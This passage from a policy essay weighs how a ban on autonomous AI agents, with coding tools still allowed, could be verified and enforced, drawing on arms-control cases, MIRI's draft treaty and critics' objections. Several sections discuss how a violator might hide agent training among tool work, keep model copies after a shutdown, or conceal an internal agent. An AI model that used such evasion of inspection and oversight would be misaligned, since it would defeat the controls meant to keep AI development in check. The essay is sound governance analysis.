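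The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere, but they knew this was untrue. In an internal note from December 1986, available from George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar faced the wrong way and contradicted the treaty. In July 1988, the Soviets offered to dismantle it if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, but the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that they still denied any violation. The United States refused to bargain, and its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that even stopping construction completely would not be enough and that no new treaty on strategic weapons was possible while the radar stood.

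The Soviets stopped building the radar in October 1988. A year later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it had openly violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters." In May 1990, nearly seven years after the satellite found the radar, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the first evidence of demolition. Russian radio was still reporting delays in April 1992, according to a list of broadcasts from JPRS (1992), a US government translation service.

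The United States could easily prove that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was a violation, because satellites showed where it stood and which way it faced. Michael Krepon writes in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that prominent American supporters of arms control also rejected the Soviet explanation. But the proof achieved little until Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, which the United States could withhold. Waiting also carried little risk for the United States, because the radar was unfinished and would have been an easy target in a war.

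The Soviets also had little to lose by giving in. Krepon cites two former Soviet experts who said the military chose Krasnoyarsk mainly because building at a permitted site in the far north would have been harder and more expensive. A government that believed its secret AI agent would provide a decisive lead would be much less willing to abandon it.

### The Russian missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles starting at a range of 500 kilometers, but let the parties test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from fixed launchers on land. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, Russia probably began secretly developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. Russia tested the missile to well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and to less than 500 from a mobile one. Each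 kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* says that Russia probably expected tests of permitted missiles at the same site to hide its violation. A developer that hid an agent's training among work on its coding tools would be doing much the same.

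American officials noticed worrying activity as early as 2008. Yet Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, notes that the State Department wrote in all its compliance reports from 2010 through 2013 that no INF issues had come up. The United States first confronted Russia in May 2013 and published its finding in July 2014. Russia refused to acknowledge the missile until the Americans named it in late 2017, by which time Russia had already deployed it. Russia then claimed that the missile flew less than 480 kilometers.

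The United States tried talks, economic measures against the companies involved, and research on its own missile. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the country would leave the treaty. The United States gave formal notice on February 2, 2019, and the treaty ended on August 2, eleven years after the first suspicions.

In this case the Americans had good evidence but kept much of it secret. Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, testified at the House Armed Services Committee hearing *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019) that allies accepted an unequivocal finding only after the United States showed them more sensitive details, which intelligence agencies had held back to protect their sources. Roberts traces such doubts partly to the 1980s, when the Reagan administration failed to convince allies that the Soviets and their proxies were using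 chemical and biological weapons in Asia, and many of those allies stopped trusting American evidence.

Russia did display the missile's canister to journalists and foreign officers in January 2019, but the Americans stayed away because a canister doesn't show how far a missile can fly. Inspectors checking compliance with a tool-only rule would have a similar problem if a developer showed them a model but not the records of what the model had been doing.

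Two other witnesses disagreed about what the United States should have done. Paula DeSutter, formerly in charge of verification at the State Department, blamed the years of silence before 2013 and warned that other countries watch whether violators face consequences. Richard Lugar, a former senator, thought that withdrawal gave up leverage and drew attention away from the Russian violation. Both criticisms seem fair. Ford reports that Russia had openly wanted to end or change the treaty since at least 2004, so the threat to end it was weak. The American response was restorative in Iklé's sense, because it freed the United States to build the same missiles but took nothing away from Russia.

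The United States could tolerate the delay because, as Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017, the missile gave Russia no significant military advantage. A government facing a secret AI agent might have only a few months to act. It couldn't spend five years deciding whether to complain, so it would need to settle beforehand what evidence is sufficient and how it will respond.

### Resuming development

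The obvious response to a secret AI agent is to start building one too. Gan works out when this threat is credible by comparing what the injured country gains and loses if it restarts development instead of waiting. In the example, the country regains half of strategic control, worth 2, with a 60 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so its expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and raises the chance of a catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent, which reduces expected survival value by 0.2. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the country restarts, and a violator should expect it to.

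But restarting brings back the danger the rule exists to prevent. In Gan's example, a race is four times as likely as mutual compliance to end in a catastrophe. A country that joined because it feared a catastrophe may not carry out its threat to restart. If it valued survival at more than 3 instead of 1, or put the risk of a race above 53 percent, it would rather wait while its rival broke out. The governments most afraid of agents may therefore find it hardest to deter others by threatening to build them.

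A restart also leaves the violator with its agent. At best it prevents a monopoly, and only if the injured country catches up in time. A country with strong coding tools might turn one into an agent within weeks, but a country without a leading developer would have nothing to restart. Preparing for a restart would help, but the other side may mistake a team standing ready to build an agent for one already building it.

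### Sanctions and shutting down computing

Sanctions carry less risk, and they sometimes work. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, said they played an important part in getting its government to accept American demands. But North Korea later left the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and tested a bomb. A violator that expects a decisive lead within months has little reason to fear sanctions, whose damage builds up over years, especially if it thinks its rivals will lift them once it is ahead.

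Sanctions are most credible when they do little harm to the countries imposing them and many countries join in. Roberts observes that governments rarely rally against cheating that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear program, for example, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. The most useful sanctions against a country secretly developing an AI agent would cut off new chips, spare parts and rented computing, though the country could still use the chips it already had.

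Shutting down the chips that run a secret agent would remove more of the benefit of the violation, because the agent can't work without them. This threat is credible when the chips are at a declared site and the host government cooperates, or when they belong to a foreign cloud company, which can cut off a customer in minutes. If the chips are at a hidden site in a hostile country, outsiders can't shut them down without force.

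Even after a complete shutdown, a violator may still have copies of its model. Satellites could watch the Soviets take down a radar 30 stories high, and the Soviets had no hidden spare. But DeepSeek's V3 model, with 671 billion parameters at about one byte each, fits on a portable drive. A violator could hand over its chips and its model but keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't.

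A violator could keep a copy of the agent after inspectors stop the project. Running the copy would take chips, so inspectors would have to monitor the violator's access to them for years. They would also have less time to react, and would need a higher monthly rate of detection to deter the country as well as before. The copy would gradually matter less if everyone else's permitted tools improved, but even a violation that inspectors found and stopped could leave the agreement weaker than it was.

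### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has tried to write the responses down in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit training a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or training an existing model further with more than 10^23. On the earlier assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the second limit in about three days, and DeepSeek used roughly twice that limit to turn V3 into R1. The treaty would therefore cover much of the training that turns tools into agents, but not a developer that only runs an existing model in a loop.

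A country that suspects a violation first asks for an explanation. The accused country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, an Executive Council can approve an inspection, and the host country must then grant access within 24 hours. The Council at first consists only of the United States and China. If it acted at once, inspectors could arrive about a week after the first request.

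If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, countries must try other measures first. A country that takes Protective Action must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the other countries promise not to retaliate if it follows the rules.

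The draft also addresses some of the problems that slowed the response to the Russian missile. Any unauthorized development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what a developer intended. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other countries may still attack it after it leaves if it pursues superintelligence.

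However, the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself or a finding against itself. The Council's procedures would therefore work best against smaller countries. Enforcement between the two leading powers would depend mostly on Protective Actions, which any member may take on "credible evidence" without waiting for the Council. Scher and colleagues consider the threat of these actions central to the agreement. But it seems very unlikely that either power would accept a strike on its data centers just because it had promised not to retaliate.

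### Deterrence by sabotage

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a similar threat that doesn't depend on a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating if necessary to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers. They argue that the leading powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make this standoff more stable, they want governments to spell out the steps of escalation and build data centers away from cities.

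Sabotage is a credible threat when it is cheap, easy to deny and unlikely to start a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in about 2010. Both countries also bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China have them, so a threat to bomb data centers in either country would be much less credible.

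An attack may also fail to remove the benefit of the violation. It would do the most damage to a large training run, which needs many chips in one place. Copies of a finished agent could survive elsewhere, and if an internal agent is hidden among customer traffic, attackers might not be able to identify a target.

Uncertain detection makes this kind of deterrence especially dangerous. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, but under the AI version it must attack before its rival succeeds, when it may be wrong about what the rival is doing. Suppose a correct attack restores compliance, worth 2.5 to the attacker in Gan's example, when the rival's breakout would have left it with 0.6. That is a gain of 1.9. A mistaken attack replaces a working agreement, also worth 2.5, with a race worth 1.0, for a loss of 1.5. Attacking is therefore worthwhile if the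 probability that the rival is guilty exceeds 1.5 / 3.4, or 44 percent, even though attacks at that threshold would be mistaken more than half the time.

If a correct attack averted a loss ten times as large, attacking would be worthwhile at only a 7 percent chance of guilt. In the earlier example of inspectors testing 1,000 sites, a site that failed the first test had an 8 percent chance of being guilty, which is above that threshold. Counting the risk of war would raise both thresholds. But people who think agents are more decisive might attack on weaker evidence. Fear of attack would also give honest developers a reason to conceal and fortify their data centers, which would make them look guilty.

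### Enforcement within a country

A government has easier options against companies on its own territory. Its police can search a building and take the chips, and a company can't threaten war. It can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. A dishonest company could still keep a copy, but its employees would risk prison by using it.

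Fines alone are unlikely to deter secret development. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for prohibited uses of AI. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $3.5 billion. If the company had a 32 percent chance of getting caught and would lose the agent when caught, that fine would deter it only if the agent was worth less than about $1.6 billion to it. If it could pay the fine and keep the agent, the threshold would be about $1.1 billion. A company that expected to automate AI research would probably value the agent at far more than either amount.

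Criminal penalties fall on individuals, who can't pass them on to shareholders. The Sanders and Casar bill would jail violators, and Scher and colleagues cite the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which set fines and prison terms for unauthorized disclosures. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. A national agency could get to know many of these people and make sure they understand the law.

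Prosecutors would still have to prove that a system was an agent and that the defendant knew it. A developer who said that it was only a coding tool might create enough doubt for an acquittal. It would be simpler to prosecute people for hiding a training run or falsifying a log. Under American law, chief executives must already certify their companies' financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A tool-only law could similarly require executives to certify how their chips had been used.

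Rewards could give employees a reason to report violations before the work is finished. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. On a $3.5 billion fine, that would be at least $350 million, enough to rival almost any salary or bonus. If rewards made each of 500 people who knew about an agent ten times as likely to report it, the chance of a report within a month would rise from 4 to 34 percent, just above Gan's threshold. To discourage false accusations, the government should pay only after confirming a violation, and it would need its own fund in case the company couldn't pay.

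Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, void contracts that silence them, and offer them asylum. They leave cash rewards out of their draft treaty, noting that governments might see these as paying citizens to defect. That objection is weaker when a government rewards its own citizens for reporting a company.

Domestic prosecution won't work if the government is running the project, or has decided it needs the company to stay ahead of a foreign rival. Scher and colleagues therefore propose holding each country responsible for what its companies do. A rival country could then treat a government's failure to prosecute as a violation in itself, even without proof that the government had ordered the work.

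## Whether weak verification makes a tool-only regime pointless

Governments could prepare all of these responses and still rarely detect a violation. Some critics, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a rule this hard to enforce would be worse than no rule at all. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They write about AI agreements in general, but their objections apply even more strongly to a tool-only rule, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can recognize agents.

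### Whether only the honest would obey

Dodge and Hochberg believe China wants agreements on AI because it plans to break them. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They see the same pattern in Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, which the other signatories knew about and did little to stop.

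Enforcement in China could also fail without any plan to cheat. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a proposed treaty that would rely on national regulators with some independence from politicians. It uses examples from Chinese regulation of technology, finance and energy to argue that a treaty has to allow for how each country's institutions really work.

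The Soviet biological weapons program is the best precedent for the critics. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, while the Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its program through Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible. Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992. The United States gave up little by joining the treaty, since President Nixon had already decided that a country with nuclear weapons didn't need biological ones. The treaty also gave the American and British governments a rule to cite when they confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, after the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected.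 Boris Yeltsin ordered the program closed in 1992, though doubts remain about whether Russia closed all of it. But a rule that takes effect 20 years late would be no use against an agent that gave its owner a decisive lead within months.

Even so, a rule that only honest people obeyed would restrain a lot of people. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and their employees and investors generally avoid serious crimes whether or not anyone is watching. Under the bill from Sanders and Casar, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, expects domestic law to be quite effective. He points out that governments already forbid some research on chemical and biological weapons, and that a sincere effort to enforce such laws usually deters a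 great deal, though he grants that people would have stronger incentives to break the law with AI.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that if an international agreement made frontier AI research a crime, the total effort going into it would fall to about 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, because researchers would fear prison and disgrace and investors would pull out.

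The basis for this estimate is very weak. Scher calls it informal and speculative, says it depends on how credible enforcement is, and gives no calculation. It also concerns a halt to research toward superintelligence, which would outlaw most of what the leading laboratories do. Under a tool-only rule, companies would keep hiring researchers, raising money and publishing papers about tools, and a violator could use much of that work to build an agent. Even if the estimate were right, ten percent of today's effort could be spread across a few hundred hobbyists and small companies or concentrated in one large government laboratory.

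The critics are therefore right that a weakly verified rule would mostly constrain people who intended to obey it. How serious this objection is depends on how dangerous those people's work would have been. If even careful companies might lose control of an agent, stopping them has some value even while others cheat.

### Whether the least scrupulous would gain the lead

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China, which they think is behind in both models and chips, gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* likewise objects to a moratorium because China is not slowing down. Some people who want more regulation agree. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and might accept a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent, unilateral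 ban.

A violator could catch up with a country that had stopped, even with far fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. A violator with a tenth of that country's computing would need algorithms ten times as efficient to catch up, which takes 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A violator with a hundredth would need 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years.

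Those times assume that algorithms keep improving as fast as before, but Carlsmith expects a pause to slow that improvement. Scher's estimate gives a rough idea of how much. If progress varies with the square root of research effort, as Gan assumes for computing, then a fall in effort to 10 percent of its earlier level would make algorithms improve about a third as fast, and the violator with a tenth of the computing would need seven years instead of two. At 1 percent, it would need 22 years. A tool-only rule would slow the violator less than this, because so much research would remain legal.

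Researchers working in secret can read what others publish, but they also can't present their own results or easily hire people who might improve them. Scher adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. A project too small to run large experiments may not find out which of its ideas work at scale.

Countries that are behind also depend partly on the leader. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Dodge and Hochberg provide some support for this, saying that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models, against their developers' rules. A developer that advances by copying can get close to the leader but has trouble getting past it.

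This reply works better for a pause than for a tool-only rule. Under a tool-only rule, American tools would keep improving, Chinese companies could keep copying them, and turning a good copied tool into an agent might take only weeks. The country that obeyed the rule could probably build its own agent about as quickly, but it would start only after finding out that it needed one.

A government could limit its losses by making the rule conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single AI company that would end if nobody else followed. In the meantime, staff would work on products and on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), so they would be available to restart. Similarly, a country could adopt a tool-only rule for a year and let it lapse unless its rival adopted one too, which would risk at most a year's lead. But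 it would still have to find out whether the rival was following its own rule or had only announced it, so a conditional rule protects better against open refusal than against secret cheating.

### Whether a treaty would make governments complacent

Dodge and Hochberg also claim that arms control treaties made it harder for the United States to learn about the weapons those treaties covered. A country that obeys a treaty stops working on a weapon, while one that cheats keeps learning how to use it and perhaps how to defend against it. A government that had never built a modern agent might not recognize the signs that a rival had one. It might also have cut its budget for defenses, since voters would wonder why it was preparing for something a treaty forbids.

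Officials who have signed an agreement may also prefer not to hear that it is failing. The State Department's years of silence about the Russian missile are consistent with this. In the Versailles case that Dodge and Hochberg cite, the other governments knew about the violations but didn't want to act, so it is not an example of false assurance.

An agreement can also improve intelligence. Scher notes that treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), from SALT I to New START, explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with that monitoring. Without a treaty, either side could have hidden whatever it liked. If a tool-only agreement required countries to declare their large data centers, each government would learn a good deal about its rival even if the declarations were incomplete.

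Governments could also preserve their expertise by licensing a few secure laboratories to study agents. One could use only as many chips as a violator might have hidden, to learn what a secret project of that size could achieve. The Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar exception for defensive research. But defensive research on pathogens can look like weapons research to outsiders. A licensed agent laboratory would look even more like a violation, because it would contain an agent, which the regime otherwise bans.

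Complacency seems the easiest to reduce of the problems critics raise, because each government can mostly guard against it on its own. A clean report is only weak evidence of compliance when inspectors would miss most cheats. An intelligence agency that understood this would keep looking, and a sensible government would keep paying for defenses, though it is less certain that elected leaders would.

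### Whether any penalty could outweigh the prize

Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero," because those governments regard AI as essential to their power. If the governments do see AI that way, the earlier calculations support the critics. Deterring a violator who expects a very large gain could require a detection probability above 90 percent, which current methods can't achieve.

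Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence reply that there is no such prize, because a state that built a superintelligence would lose control of it, as anyone else would. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity, and Browne (2026), a former British defense secretary, makes the same argument. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of North Korea, whose government broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them on its enemies, because it knows that nobody would win.

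Carlsmith illustrates how fear could lead to restraint. Suppose a country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent. Suppose the country values extinction at 0 and a world it leads at 1. Rushing is then worth 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a world that nobody dominates. The country should hold back if it values that shared world at more than 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56.

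In such a case, it can be stable for both countries to rush or for both to hold back, and what each does depends on what it expects of the other. This helps reconcile two articles from late 2026 that seem to disagree. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) says that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Mutual restraint can be the best outcome for both countries and still collapse if neither can see what the other is doing. If both are very afraid, weak verification may be enough to sustain it, because neither will much want to cheat.

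The evidence that governments are that afraid is mixed. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that President Trump said on November 20 that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. A few days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

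The campaigners' reply also works poorly for a tool-only rule, because it assumes the forbidden system is too dangerous for anyone to want. A general agent that works about as well as a good engineer is much less frightening than a superintelligence, and companies already use agents every day. A government could fear superintelligence and still want to run ten thousand of these agents in secret. The critics' argument about penalties therefore remains strong for states, though it is weaker for companies and individuals, whom a court can punish.

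### Whether violators could deny everything

Dodge and Hochberg note that one model can do legal work, phishing and protein design on the same day, without any change an inspector could see. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of this part of their article.) A violator accused of running an agent could call it an advanced coding tool and show inspectors a hundred honest companies with similar systems. The sponsors of the Senate bill have made this defense easier by saying, as Reason notes, that AI already in use has traits their bill would ban.

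The vaguer the rule, the more it also disadvantages honest companies relative to violators. A careful company that can't tell exactly what is prohibited will give up some permitted work to be safe, while a violator will go right up to the limit, or past it, and argue about the definition afterwards.

Even a weakly verified rule gives a rival agreed grounds for asking what a data center is doing. Without a rule, the owner can simply refuse to discuss it. Under a rule, refusals and false answers can persuade other governments that something is wrong. Few people in the West believed the Soviet explanation of the radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviets eventually abandoned that explanation.

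Violators would also find it harder to excuse themselves by disputing definitions if the parties had agreed on warning signs in advance. Wagman proposes shared warning signs for AI, along with enforceable brakes. For a tool-only rule, they might include an unreported cluster of chips, a gap in the logs or a canceled inspection. None of these requires anyone to define an agent. But a developer that keeps good logs and describes its agent as a tool would show none of these signs, so someone would eventually have to define "agent". Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions but deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should forbid. Advocates have done less to answer this objection than any other the critics raise.

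### Three worlds compared

Whether a weakly verified tool-only rule is better than none depends on where the danger comes from. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten developers could build a general agent. Eight would obey a tool-only rule, and two would break it however likely they were to be caught. With no rule, all ten work at full speed. Under a weakly verified rule, inspectors have a 30 percent chance of stopping each secret project soon after it starts, and any project they miss runs at 40 percent of full speed. Under a well-verified rule, the chance of stopping each project rises to 95 percent, and everything else stays the same.

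People who mainly fear accidents care about the number of projects and how fast they go. Suppose each full-speed project has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With no rule, the chance of at least one catastrophe from ten projects over five years is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 percent. A secret project at 40 percent speed has a 0.8 percent chance per year, or 3.9 percent over five years. Since inspectors may stop either project, the total risk from both is about 5 percent under the leaky rule and 0.4 percent under the well-verified one. Even the leaky rule is therefore a large improvement, because it stops eight projects and slows down the other two.

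If the first agent lets its owner dominate everyone else, a leaky rule can be worse than no rule. With no rule and equal speeds, there is a 20 percent chance that one of the two unscrupulous developers comes first. Under a rule, the other eight no longer compete, so a violator wins unless inspectors stop both secret projects. The chance of that is 1 − 0.3², or 91 percent, under the leaky rule, and 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent, under the well-verified rule.

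Many people fear both outcomes. To combine them, suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if an honest developer builds the first agent, 60 percent if a violator does, and 10 percent if nobody does. These are Carlsmith's illustrative figures for superintelligence, applied here to a very dangerous agent. With no rule, the risk is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60, or 52 percent. The last column of the table gives the risk in each world.

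| World | Catastrophe from accidents within five years | A violator builds the first agent | Extinction, using Carlsmith's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 64% | 20% | 52% |
| Leaky rule | 5% | 91% | 56% |
| Well-verified rule | 0.4% | 10% | 15% |

On the combined measure, the leaky rule is slightly worse than no rule, but a small change could reverse this. The leaky rule would be better if inspectors had more than a 40 percent chance of stopping each project. It would also be better if a 30 percent chance of getting caught were enough to deter one of the two violators, since the risk would then be 45 percent. Current methods might achieve either change for mislabelled training or a large hidden project, but probably not for an internal agent.

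Other changes to the example would favor the critics. If the violators start out behind, they have less than a 20 percent chance of winning an open race, so a leaky rule helps them more. The last column also counts only extinction. A country that would hate to live under its rival's control should count that harm too, and the leaky rule makes such control more likely. But the example also leaves out the benefit of delay. A project at 40 percent speed takes two and a half times as long, and the rest of the world could use that time to prepare defenses or improve its inspections.

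The well-verified rule does best in every column, but it isn't available yet. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate for verifying rules on data-center computing already assumes that developers will learn to train one model across many small sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It proposes that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data-center staff, question them and examine the hardware, which it says would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. Neither source settles how to recognize an agent that a company runs for its own use.

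Very strong verification could also be dangerous. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. He finds even compute monitoring somewhat scary, and thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research with high confidence would be "extremely scary." The example leaves this risk out, and someone who took it seriously might prefer a rule under which a few violations went undetected.

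### What the objections establish

Critics often switch between three claims that need different evidence. The first, that nobody can verify a tool-only rule perfectly, is true, if only because the line between tools and agents is vague. But governments have signed useful treaties without perfect verification, so this isn't a reason to reject the rule.

A stronger claim is that a tool-only rule can't deter a determined state. The arguments about the prize and about Soviet biological weapons support this fairly well, at least for a state that expects a decisive advantage, can keep its staff quiet and doesn't fear its own agent. They don't show that every state is like this, and they are weak evidence about companies, which have more to fear from the police and employ people who can resign and talk.

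In the example, a leaky rule is worse than no rule only if it matters a lot who wins, the rule deters few of the likely violators, and those who obey can't restart in time. All three conditions could be true of the United States and China, and a government that believes they are should not sign such an agreement. They are less likely to be true of a rule that covers companies within one country, if foreign rivals are well behind or bound by a similar rule.

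Dodge and Hochberg don't treat all leaky controls as useless. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and technical talent. They describe how smugglers and cloud services get around the existing controls, and respond by calling for stricter enforcement. They cite estimates that the Western advantage in these technologies could last five to ten years. Their position is consistent, because export controls hinder a rival even when they leak, whereas a treaty would also restrain the United States. But it means they object more to giving up a lead than to weak verification, and someone who thinks the lead is dangerous has no reason to share that objection.
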